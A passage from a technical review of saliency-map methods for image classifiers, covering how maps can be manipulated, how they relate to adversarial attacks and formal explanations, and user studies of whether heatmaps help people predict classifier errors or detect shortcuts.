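| DiffGradCAM, highest rival | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |

Subtracting the average of the rival classes clearly helps on three networks but not on ConvNeXt. Grad-CAM++ does about as well on those three without using differences, so canceling an addition common to all classes can't be the only way to resist the manipulation. On unaltered networks, the average version can replace Grad-CAM with almost no change to the maps, probably because the 999 rivals' weights nearly cancel.

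The results are less conclusive than they look. Piland and colleagues do not report how accurate the ImageNet networks were after the extra training, so some of the change in the maps may reflect a real change in what the networks do. A small difference between maps can also be a bad sign, because an edge filter, which ignores the network, would score a perfect 0. And an attacker who expected DiffGradCAM could train a network to mislead it.

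### Is a manipulated map a false one?

Ghorbani and colleagues' attack keeps the predicted class, but the model's behavior can still change. In the example with the factor of 200, both gradients are correct. At (0.02, 0) the score is five times as sensitive to the second input as to the first, and at (0, 0.02) the reverse is true. A map that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of the two images. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly explain that their attack works because a small step can take an image to a place where the gradient points in another direction.

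So the fact that a map can be manipulated does not show, without further evidence, that it misrepresents the score's sensitivity to the pixels. The evidence of unfaithfulness is much stronger when the map changes but the network's output stays the same for every input, because the change in the map cannot then come from a change in how the score depends on the pixels. This was the case in the earlier examples, where the maps from DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation changed with the network's construction.

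Hoax maps are a harder case. When someone adds the same amount to every score, Grad-CAM still describes the score correctly, and the mistake is to read the map as an explanation of the decision. If a network was trained to produce a hoax map, the cells at the edge of the grid may hold real evidence, because each cell can draw on a large part of the image. The network could have learned to move information about the center of the eye to the edge.

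Covering the border of the image and running the network again would help to show whether the network relied on the border. If the prediction stays the same, the border was not what mattered. Piland and colleagues rejected insertion and deletion tests because these measure sensitivity to changed pixels, not vulnerability to manipulation. That is a fair reason not to use them to measure vulnerability, but without some test of this kind, the ImageNet results show only that the maps moved.

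Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an invisible change to the scan would move the biopsy site, the map is a poor guide, even if it accurately describes the network's gradient at that exact scan. An unchanged map doesn't rule out manipulation either, since Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, designed perturbations that change the prediction while keeping the map nearly the same.

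Maps can also be wrong without any tampering. ProtoTree classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, called prototypes, and shows the matching parts by enlarging one cell of a coarse grid. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, found that 35.4% of the prototypes seemed to show background, such as branches, with almost no bird. When they traced the same matches back to the pixels with a form of relevance propagation, the figure was 0.5%. Blacking out the pixels marked by the enlarged cells affected the match about as little as blacking out random pixels, while blacking out those found by relevance propagation affected it more. ProtoTree's standard visualisation had made the classifier look biased towards the background when it was using the birds.

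## Whether attack maps and explanation maps pick out the same pixels

In the four-pixel classifier, which pixel ranks first depends on the kind of influence measured. The table gives the results for the image (1, 0.45, 0, 0.7), which the classifier labels s with a lead of 1.6 over t.

| Measure | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Chosen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (size of the gradient of s) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
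| Usefulness to an attacker (JSMA, raising) | 8, but already white | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Class evidence (CAM of s) | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Contribution (integrated gradients, black baseline) | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Removal (drop in s when painted black) | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 2 |

The last three rows show what supports s in the present image. An attacker wants to know which change would move the classifier toward t, and that also depends on the score of t and how far each pixel can still change. Pixel 1 supports s, but it can't get any brighter, and darkening it slightly would increase the lead of s. Pixel 3 supports nothing, but an attacker can change it all the way from black to white.

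JSMA also differs from the explanations because it relies on the rates at which small pixel changes alter the scores. If the attacker instead tries every possible value of each pixel, the largest falls in the lead of s are 0, 2.8, 1 and 1.8 for the four pixels. Pixel 2 now comes first for the attacker as well, and the whole order matches that of the CAM of s minus the CAM of t, (−1, 1.8, 0, 0.8). The orders match because each pixel's lowest possible contribution to the lead is −1, reached when the pixel is white, so the largest fall it can cause is its present contribution plus 1.

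Attack maps and explanation maps can pick out the same pixels when they compare the same two classes and consider changes of the same size. An exact match depends on the pixels not interacting and the classifier treating them alike, which is not true of real networks.

### Overlap between the regions used and the regions attacked

Most attacks that keep changes faint spread them over the whole picture, which makes the attack hard to locate. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduces StrAttack, which concentrates its changes in a few blocks of the image. It penalizes the L2 norm of the changes in each block, summed across blocks, which pushes the changes in most blocks to exactly zero. When StrAttack made a classifier label an ostrich as a unicycle, the changed blocks traced the frame of a unicycle.

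To measure the overlap with an explanation, they divide the size of the change inside the map's top region by the size of the whole change:

score = ‖change inside the top region‖ / ‖whole change‖

Xu, Liu and colleagues applied this score to 5,000 ImageNet examples in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019), taking the top 30% of each map as the region. StrAttack overlapped most with these regions, and an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) overlapped least. FGSM shifts every pixel value by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Results were similar for CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE.

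The score should be compared with its chance level, which is above zero. Sizes are square roots of sums of squares, so an attack that changed every pixel equally would score √0.3 ≈ 0.55. A sparse attack that chose its blocks at random would score no higher on average. StrAttack's advantage over the sign-based attack is therefore evidence that it favors the regions these maps highlight.

Xu and colleagues also asked what each part of the change does. They restored one 13 × 13 block of the attacked image at a time and recorded two effects, which they combined in a ratio:

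r = log₂(the block's gain for the target class / the block's loss for the true class)

A block with r above 1 mainly promotes the target, and one with r below −1 mainly suppresses the true class. In the four-pixel example, raising pixel 4 increases t by 1.2 and reduces s by 0.6, so r is exactly 1. Painting pixel 2 black reduces s by 1.8 and leaves t unchanged, so it only suppresses the true class.

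In their pictures, the suppressing blocks lay where CAM found evidence for the true class in the original image. When the attack changed a Japanese spaniel's label to "bullfrog", for example, these blocks covered the dog's face. The promoting blocks lay where CAM found evidence for the target class in the attacked image. This second match is partly circular, because the attack helped to produce that evidence. The first match is more informative, but it also means there is little reason to expect an attack that works mainly by promotion to match the original class's map.

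Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues (2020), in *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images*, found only modest overlap between the image regions important to a classifier and those changed by an attack. They trained VGG-16 on pairs of classes, took the important region from class activation maps, and defined the attacked region as the pixels that FGSM had changed beyond a threshold. The average structural similarity between the two regions was about 0.2 for handwritten digits and clothing, and 0.3 for cats and dogs. When they combined the regions of all images in a class, the similarity fell to nearly 0 for digits and clothing, and to 0.09 for cats and dogs.

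FGSM is a poor choice for this comparison because it changes every value by the same amount, unless the gradient is zero or the value is already at its limit. The "attacked region" therefore largely shows where the picture had room to change, and is weak evidence of which pixels an attacker most needs.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues then blocked out the pixels that were attacked but not important, and attacked again. Accuracy under attack rose from 6% to 46% for blood cells infected with malaria and from 8% to 45% for healthy ones. For cats it stayed at 3%, and for dogs it fell from 7% to 3%. Blocking also lowered accuracy on unattacked cats from 99% to 85%, so the map had missed something the network used. Blocking random regions of the same size would have shown how much of the gain for blood cells depended on which pixels were blocked.

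### Moving an attack and finding it again

If an attack depends on a region rather than on one exact pixel, it should still work when shifted slightly. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with LeNet (a small early convolutional network) and a ResNet. When the one-pixel attack succeeded on an image, they applied the same change to one of the eight adjacent pixels of the original image, and separately to a random pixel.

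| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original one-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The last two rows are shares of the images on which the original attack had fooled the classifier. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the areas of the image that each detector responds to, rather than in single pixels. Changing one pixel alters the response of every detector whose receptive field contains it, and neighboring pixels share most of those fields.

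But two thirds of the shifted attacks failed, so the exact pixel matters too. Successful attacks also tended to be near the center of the image, where the object usually is, whereas random pixels fall anywhere. A random pixel at the same distance from the center would have been a fairer control. Still, the result suggests that it makes more sense to compare an attack with a map by region than by pixel.

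Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, turned the question around and asked whether an explanation can find where an attack took place. They divided 112 of their own photographs into segments and attacked up to ten of the largest in each, one at a time, so that the network Inception v3 answered "wolf spider". This gave 608 attacked images, each with a known attacked region. They compared that region with the pixels a map ranked highest, using the Jaccard index:

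J = (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in either set)

They repeated this for 20 sizes of the highlighted area and ranked the three methods at each size. LIME had the best average rank at 1.36, followed by guided backpropagation at 2.06 and the plain gradient at 2.58. All three did better than random pixels.

The gradient of the attacked image shows what a further small change would do, not what the attack has already done. This may explain why the gradient came last even though the attack itself follows gradients. Integrated gradients with the original image as the baseline would give nonzero attributions only to pixels the attack changed, but computing them requires the original image.

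LIME also had an advantage unrelated to faithfulness, because it highlights whole segments and the attacked regions were also segments, though from a different algorithm. Scattered pixels overlap poorly with a compact region even when they are concentrated there. Random segments would have been a better control for LIME than random pixels. Göpfert and colleagues note that pixels outside the attacked region can also contribute to the "wolf spider" classification, so even a perfect explanation might not score 1.

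### Attacks guided by an explanation

If explanations find the pixels that matter to an attacker, confining an attack to those pixels should barely weaken it. *CAMERAS* (2021) tested this by restricting projected gradient descent (PGD) to the regions ranked highly by its own high-resolution variant of class activation mapping. PGD takes many small sign-based steps while keeping each value within a fixed distance of the original. The restricted attack fooled the network as often as the unrestricted one and was much harder to see. *CAMERAS* also proposes using attacks to check saliency maps, arguing that both are meant to find the pixels with the most effect on the prediction. That is true of sensitivity maps, but a map of contributions or class evidence is meant to show something different and could fail the check while being correct.

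The most detailed figures are from January 2026. Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *DDSA*, rank the pixels by integrated gradients with a blank baseline and attack only those above a threshold:

attacked image = x + ε · B · sign(gradient of the loss)

B is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 for the rest. The table gives the success rate on 18-layer ResNets as the attacked share of the image shrinks. PGD-60 takes 60 steps.

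| Images | Attack | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 84.36% | 83.21% | 80.88% | 76.06% |
| | PGD-60 | 99.87% | 99.77% | 99.51% | 98.64% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | FGSM | 78.52% | 78.36% | 78.14% | 76.25% |
| | PGD-60 | 89.11% | 87.88% | 85.89% | 83.11% |

The attacks don't need the whole image, but it's unclear whether they need the explanation map to choose the pixels. PGD-60 succeeds on nearly every CIFAR-10 image when it can change every pixel, so it might also succeed with a random 40% of them. Hu and colleagues found that their selection raised the classifier's loss more than random pixels did at every selection size. But they report this comparison only as loss, not as success rates, so it doesn't show how many of the successes depended on the map.

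An attacker could also select pixels by the plain gradient, which the attack has to compute anyway. The damage from a small sign-based step is proportional to the summed sizes of the gradient over the changed pixels, so the best pixels to select are those with the largest gradients. In the four-pixel example, suppose an attacker may change one pixel by 0.01. Integrated gradients for s would select pixel 2, where the change can reduce the lead of s by 0.04, but the same change at pixel 4 can reduce it by 0.06. Comparing integrated gradients with the plain gradient would show whether they add anything for an attacker, which a comparison with random pixels can't show.

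The practical case for the method is even weaker for a single image, because integrated gradients needs many backward passes, while FGSM needs only one. Hu and colleagues report time savings of 80–97%, but these come from a separate rule that skips images of unimportant classes.

### Sparse attacks as counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation for a label such as "husky" is the closest meaningful image that the classifier would label something else. Finding one is nearly the same as finding an adversarial example, and Heshmati and colleagues argue that ATOS can do both. For this they use a version that groups neighboring pixels in overlapping windows, so the changes form connected patches instead of specks. They also keep the changes faint with a penalty that approximates the L∞ distance.

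Part of their evidence is the overlap score from StrAttack, on which grouped ATOS beat StrAttack on every network tested. But they compute the score against JSMA's adversarial saliency map, not CAM. A high score therefore means that one attack changes the pixels that score highly on another attack's map. It isn't evidence that either attack matches an explanation of the original decision.

The other part is a set of pictures made from two ImageNet images and two networks trained to be robust. In these, ATOS replaced parts of the object with recognizable features of the new class. When no target class was set, the new class was close in meaning to the original. In one case both networks ended up predicting "snail", but after different changes to the image, which Heshmati and colleagues take as a sign that each image reflects how its own network interprets the input. StrAttack also fooled the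 networks every time, but its changes to a slug, for instance, were less meaningful.

Two images show that this can happen, but not how often. On ordinary networks, the changes lay partly on the object and meant nothing to a person, which Heshmati and colleagues attribute to the networks' reliance on fragile, noise-like features. Such an image still correctly shows a nearby picture that the network labels differently, but a person can't put the change into words. The recognizable features appear to come from the robust training at least as much as from the attack, which is consistent with the cleaner gradient maps of adversarially trained networks.

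### Maps of adversarial images

Grad-CAM's developers altered a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰ and that of "tiger cat" to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Grad-CAM's maps for these classes still highlighted the dog and the cat. The developers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

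The map explains the score of "tiger cat", not the network's decision, so it isn't unfaithful just because it still shows a cat when the network no longer reports one. The tiny probability of "tiger cat" means only that the score of "airliner" was about 37 higher, not that the evidence for the cat had gone. The map would look the same even if that evidence had shrunk to a tenth everywhere, because software rescales each map for display.

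The four-pixel classifier behaves the same way. After the attack on pixel 4, it outputs t, but the CAM of s is (1, 1.8, 0, 1), so pixel 2 still comes first. The map is right, because these amounts add up to the new score of 3.8. It would be wrong only as an explanation of why the classifier now outputs t. So the picture of the dog and cat is not evidence of unfaithfulness, and it shows only that the position of the old evidence is robust. Explaining the mistake would require the map for "airliner".

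Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, looked at maps for the predicted class, which changes under attack. They attacked ImageNet images on VGG-16 in three ways. For every existing method they tried, the map of the attacked image looked the same as the map of the original. They argue that a map should change when the decision does, and that these maps can't explain the mistake.

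Their remedy starts from guided backpropagation. For photographs with several labeled objects, they found that its maps for different classes have zeros in almost exactly the same places, while the average size of the values can differ by up to 80%. The usual rescaling hides this difference. They divide each map by its total, separately for each color channel, and subtract:

max(0, map of class k / its total − map of class m / its total)

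With this change, the map for a correctly classified sheepdog highlighted the head, and the maps for the attacked versions highlighted the background and parts of the body. When an attack turned a vulture into a "kite", the highlighted area moved from the bird's head to its wings. Gu and Tresp also altered pixels in the attacked images, following the order of importance given by each map. Accuracy recovered more with their maps than with the others. This is better evidence than the pictures because it measures the effect on the classifier. They assume that the attacker doesn't know about their method.

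An unchanged map can still be correct. If the attack alters the dog's own pixels, the evidence for the wrong class may be in the same cells as the evidence for the dog.

In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) compared saliency maps for the true and the wrong class on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They used a pixel attack, which changes a few pixels strongly, and PGD, which changes all of them slightly.

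| Attack | Gradient-based map | Grad-CAM, true class | Grad-CAM, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | True class changes little, wrong class shifts to the changed pixels | Changes little | Moves toward the changed pixels or away from them |
| PGD | Becomes diffuse for both classes | Strongly distorted | Moves to where the true class's evidence had been |

With PGD, the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class therefore stays in about the same place, although the prediction and the evidence behind it have changed. This agrees with Gu and Tresp's observation, but the distorted map for the true class conflicts with the surviving dog and cat. The networks, image sizes and attacks all differ, and both results come from looking at examples, so it isn't clear which is typical. Kotyan and Vargas also made their gradient-based maps with guided backpropagation, whose maps depend only weakly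 on the class.

They read the results as support for Vargas and Su's idea that adversarial examples work by drawing the network's attention elsewhere. The pixel attack fits this idea, but PGD mostly doesn't, since the wrong class takes over the region the true class had used. A map that changes along with the prediction also doesn't show that the shift in attention caused the mistake. Restoring the original pixels only where the map highlights them, as Xu and colleagues did block by block, would test directly whether it did.

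### A duality between explanations and counterexamples

The results so far concern maps, which rank pixels but guarantee nothing. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved an exact relation in 2019 by replacing maps with sets of feature values that do come with a guarantee:

- An explanation of a prediction is a set of feature values that forces this prediction, whatever the other features are.
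- A counterexample is a set of feature values that forces a different prediction, whatever the other features are.

An explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the classifier's prediction, and a counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction. Minimal means that dropping any value would lose the guarantee. The theorem is that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample, meaning that some feature appears in both with different values. Otherwise, some input would contain both sets, and the classifier would have to give it two different predictions.

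Suppose each pixel in the four-pixel image can either keep its value or turn white. Pixel 1 is already white.

| Pixels turned white | Lead of s over t | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | s |
| 3 | 0.6 | s |
| 4 | −0.2 | t |
| 2 | −1.2 | t |

Every other combination includes pixel 2 or pixel 4 and also gives t. This leaves two counterexamples, "pixel 2 is white" and "pixel 4 is white", and one explanation, "pixel 2 is 0.45 and pixel 4 is 0.7". The explanation conflicts with each counterexample at one pixel. It must include both pixels, although an attacker needs to change only one of them.

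In general, the explanations can be found from the full set of counterexamples by looking for minimal consistent sets that conflict with each of them, and the reverse works too. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a later version for a single prediction, in which an explanation is a minimal hitting set, meaning a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every set whose change could alter the prediction. Its example has the same form as this one. The explanation consists of features 1 and 4, and changing either one can change the answer.

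The sizes are reversed when the image contains the same evidence many times. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks to tell a handwritten 5 from a 6, made every pixel black or white, and kept everything outside a small patch fixed. For a 5 with a patch of 20 pixels, they found 20 explanations of one pixel each. Fixing any one of those pixels at the right color guaranteed the answer "5". The only counterexample set all 20 pixels to the opposite color, which changed the answer to "6". For a 6 with a patch of 7 pixels, there were 7 explanations and again one counterexample.

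So the theorem guarantees only that the attack and the explanation share at least one pixel. In the digit 5, a correct explanation covers a twentieth of the pixels the attack has to change. The guarantee also doesn't extend to ordinary saliency maps, because fixing the top pixels of a heatmap usually doesn't guarantee the prediction. A counterexample may also be too far from the image to count as an adversarial example. To get an adversarial example, Ignatiev and colleagues take the counterexample closest to the image and fill in the remaining features from the image itself.

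This approach requires too much computation to use on photographs. Checking whether a set forces a prediction is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially. The researchers therefore limited the experiment to small patches that they expected to matter.

Attacks can speed up the search for explanations. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), which applies the idea to text, generates batches of sparse adversarial attacks and records which features each one changes. Every valid explanation must include at least one feature from each set, so attacks that change fewer features rule out more candidates.

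## What people can learn from the maps

People may learn nothing from a saliency map, even if it describes the classifier correctly. They may like the map, or trust the classifier more after seeing it, without getting any better at predicting what the classifier will do with the next picture or noticing when it is wrong.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies that measured how well people did a task with saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% no effect and 29.8% harm. The figures overlap because one study can have several results. Maps helped more often when people had to judge the classifier than when they had to judge the picture.

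### Liking a map and trusting the classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two early studies of Grad-CAM on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 43 workers saw visualizations of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and chose which kind each visualization depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

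In the second, 54 workers compared the reliability of VGG-16 with that of AlexNet, which is less accurate. They saw only cases that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive ratings meant that VGG-16 seemed more reliable, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The predictions were identical, so the preference must have come from the visualizations. But the workers may just have liked the neater pictures, and guided backpropagation produced most of the same preference even though it did badly in the weight test.

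People value explanations enough to give up some accuracy for them. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked 950 participants how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

They also found that people believed wrong predictions too readily. Participants who saw a prediction with its Grad-CAM map accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions of bird species and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet, they accepted 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. The study had no group without maps, so these figures don't show how much of the trust came from the maps. However, Müller cites several other studies in which maps made people agree with a classifier more often without making their own answers more accurate.

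### Predicting what the classifier will do

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues randomly assigned 166 graduates in information and communication technology to see maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps, then estimated ResNet-50's accuracy on the class and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. The first two rows of the table give the participants' errors, and the rest give scores for the maps.

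| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map on the object | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the maps or trust in the classifier. The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy best, but its lead over guided backpropagation on single photographs was not significant. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical metrics, so anyone choosing a map by those scores would have picked one that was less useful to people.

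Kares and colleagues also checked whether people did better on classes whose maps had better scores. They did for deletion scores with guided backpropagation and LIME, and for the share of the map on the object with Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. For several other metrics, the association was reversed. With LIME, for instance, people made worse estimates on classes with better insertion scores. These associations are based on only 12 classes, which differ in many ways besides their maps.

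Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from how the maps were displayed. Its maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one, and guided backpropagation's over none, although the original photograph was always shown above the map. The experiment also had no comparison group without maps. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so on a random sample someone who always answered "correct" would be wrong less than 37% of the time.

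Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared people who saw maps with people who didn't. The researchers showed 64 people with a technical background 12 photographs with a network's results, then asked whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in a new, similar photograph. Those who also saw relevance-propagation maps of the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. Across both groups, people expected the network to succeed more often than it did. They were right on 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% of those in which it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% of those in which it missed one.

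### Where, but not what

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) found that the benefit of saliency maps depends heavily on the task. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analyzed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without maps. Some groups saw saliency maps while studying, and a control group saw maps of the older kind, which mark visually striking places without using the classifier.

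The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that cannot be told apart by shape alone. The third was ResNet-50, which often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives accuracy over the three rounds relative to a group without maps, so 1 means no benefit. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
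|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the background, and plain gradients were among the best for leaves, probably because a coarse map can mark a background but not the veins of a leaf. No method helped with the foxes. Deletion scores did not predict which methods would help, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful.

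Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights the ears, the classifier might be responding to a pointed tip or a broad base. Both kinds of fox have ears, so a user who doesn't know which property matters can't predict the classifier's next answer. In their data, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. That fits the explanation, although the three tasks also differ in other ways.

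The four-pixel classifier has the same problem. A user who sees that the CAM of s ranks pixel 2 first might guess that a bright pixel 2 makes the classifier more likely to answer s, but turning the pixel white changes the answer to t.

Saliency maps can't highlight features that have no location, such as lighting or contrast. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants what the network was sensitive to. Parts and outlines of the animal, which a map can highlight, made up 83.9% of the features named by participants who saw maps and 54.6% of those named by participants who did not. Participants who saw maps mentioned color and background less, which would be a mistake if the network relied on those features.

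One remedy is to add the missing information. Müller found that maps combined with similar training images or scores for named concepts were more helpful than maps alone in every study that compared them.

### Catching wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also showed people four Grad-CAM maps of one picture, each for a different class, and asked them to pick the correct class without seeing the class names. For birds, people were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When asked instead which class the classifier had chosen, they were right 53.6% of the time on the pictures it got wrong. The maps therefore gave people some idea of what the classifier had chosen, but little idea of whether it was correct.

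In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), 320 people without special training decided whether a network's label was right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and some groups also saw a map or three similar training images. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Extra help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
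| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference, and extremal perturbations made decisions about dogs significantly worse. Two thirds of the pictures were misclassified, half of those because of an attack. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%.

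The ImageNet results look better when the attacked pictures are excluded and easy and hard cases appear in their natural proportions. People with maps beat the classifier alone by about 6–8 percentage points, and people with only its confidence score beat it by 4. But the map made without the classifier gave a similar gain, so the benefit may have come from pointing out the object rather than from explaining the decision.

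### Evidence from medical imaging

Maps helped less often in tasks where people had to judge the image itself, as doctors do. Müller reports that maps usually did not improve medical experts' classifications. In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, maps made physicians more accurate when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images. Any map that software rescales for display carries this risk, because even the map of a healthy scan then has a brightest spot.

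In a 2023 study by Jungmann and colleagues, maps alone did not improve diagnoses, but maps together with the classifier's predictions and confidence did, though the predictions could account for that gain. The form of the map can matter too. Famiglini and colleagues found in 2024 that more experienced radiologists diagnosed fractures better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps whose color showed whether the classifier had found a fracture.

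Only 8.8% of the reviewed studies, across medicine and other fields, had domain experts as participants. The clinical evidence is therefore thin, but it gives little reason to expect that adding a heatmap will make diagnosis safer.

### Finding shortcuts

Maps have a better record at exposing shortcuts, which are features that accompany a class in the training images without a real connection to it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The model did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test images. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the model misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

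The map highlighted the face and hair, but the researchers had to infer that the feature was gender. The errors and the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, confirmed this. The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested when this kind of detection works. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which all the images of one class had the same added signal, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as ignoring it if fewer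 than 10% switched.

They then compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Map | Hand X-rays, tag used | Hand X-rays, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
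| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when the network ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate. Adding or removing the tag and rerunning the classifier is a much better test of whether the tag matters.

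All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Maps of images without the tag or stripes also did not clearly show that the network relied on those signals. Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps of images that contain the suspected signal, for the class it accompanies. This requires already suspecting a signal, although *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts.

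Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only some had been warned about possible shortcuts. Without explanations, both groups gave a median rating of 4 to a classifier that relied on a shortcut. With SmoothGrad, both gave it 3, so the maps raised doubts but did not lead people to reject it. The median fell to 2 only for people who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a class.

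*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had a similar result. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. According to Müller, maps made participants less willing to recommend a biased classifier, though participants did not fully reject it. Müller also reports that maps helped people judge classifiers that relied on shortcuts but not those with mislabeled training data or randomized weights, for which participants tended to ignore the maps and go by the predicted labels.

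Even people experienced with AI need to search systematically. In interviews that Müller reviews, AI developers said maps were useful for forming and testing hypotheses about what a model relies on. But some stopped after seeing one apparent problem in a few maps, without checking whether it affected the rest of the dataset or looking for other problems.
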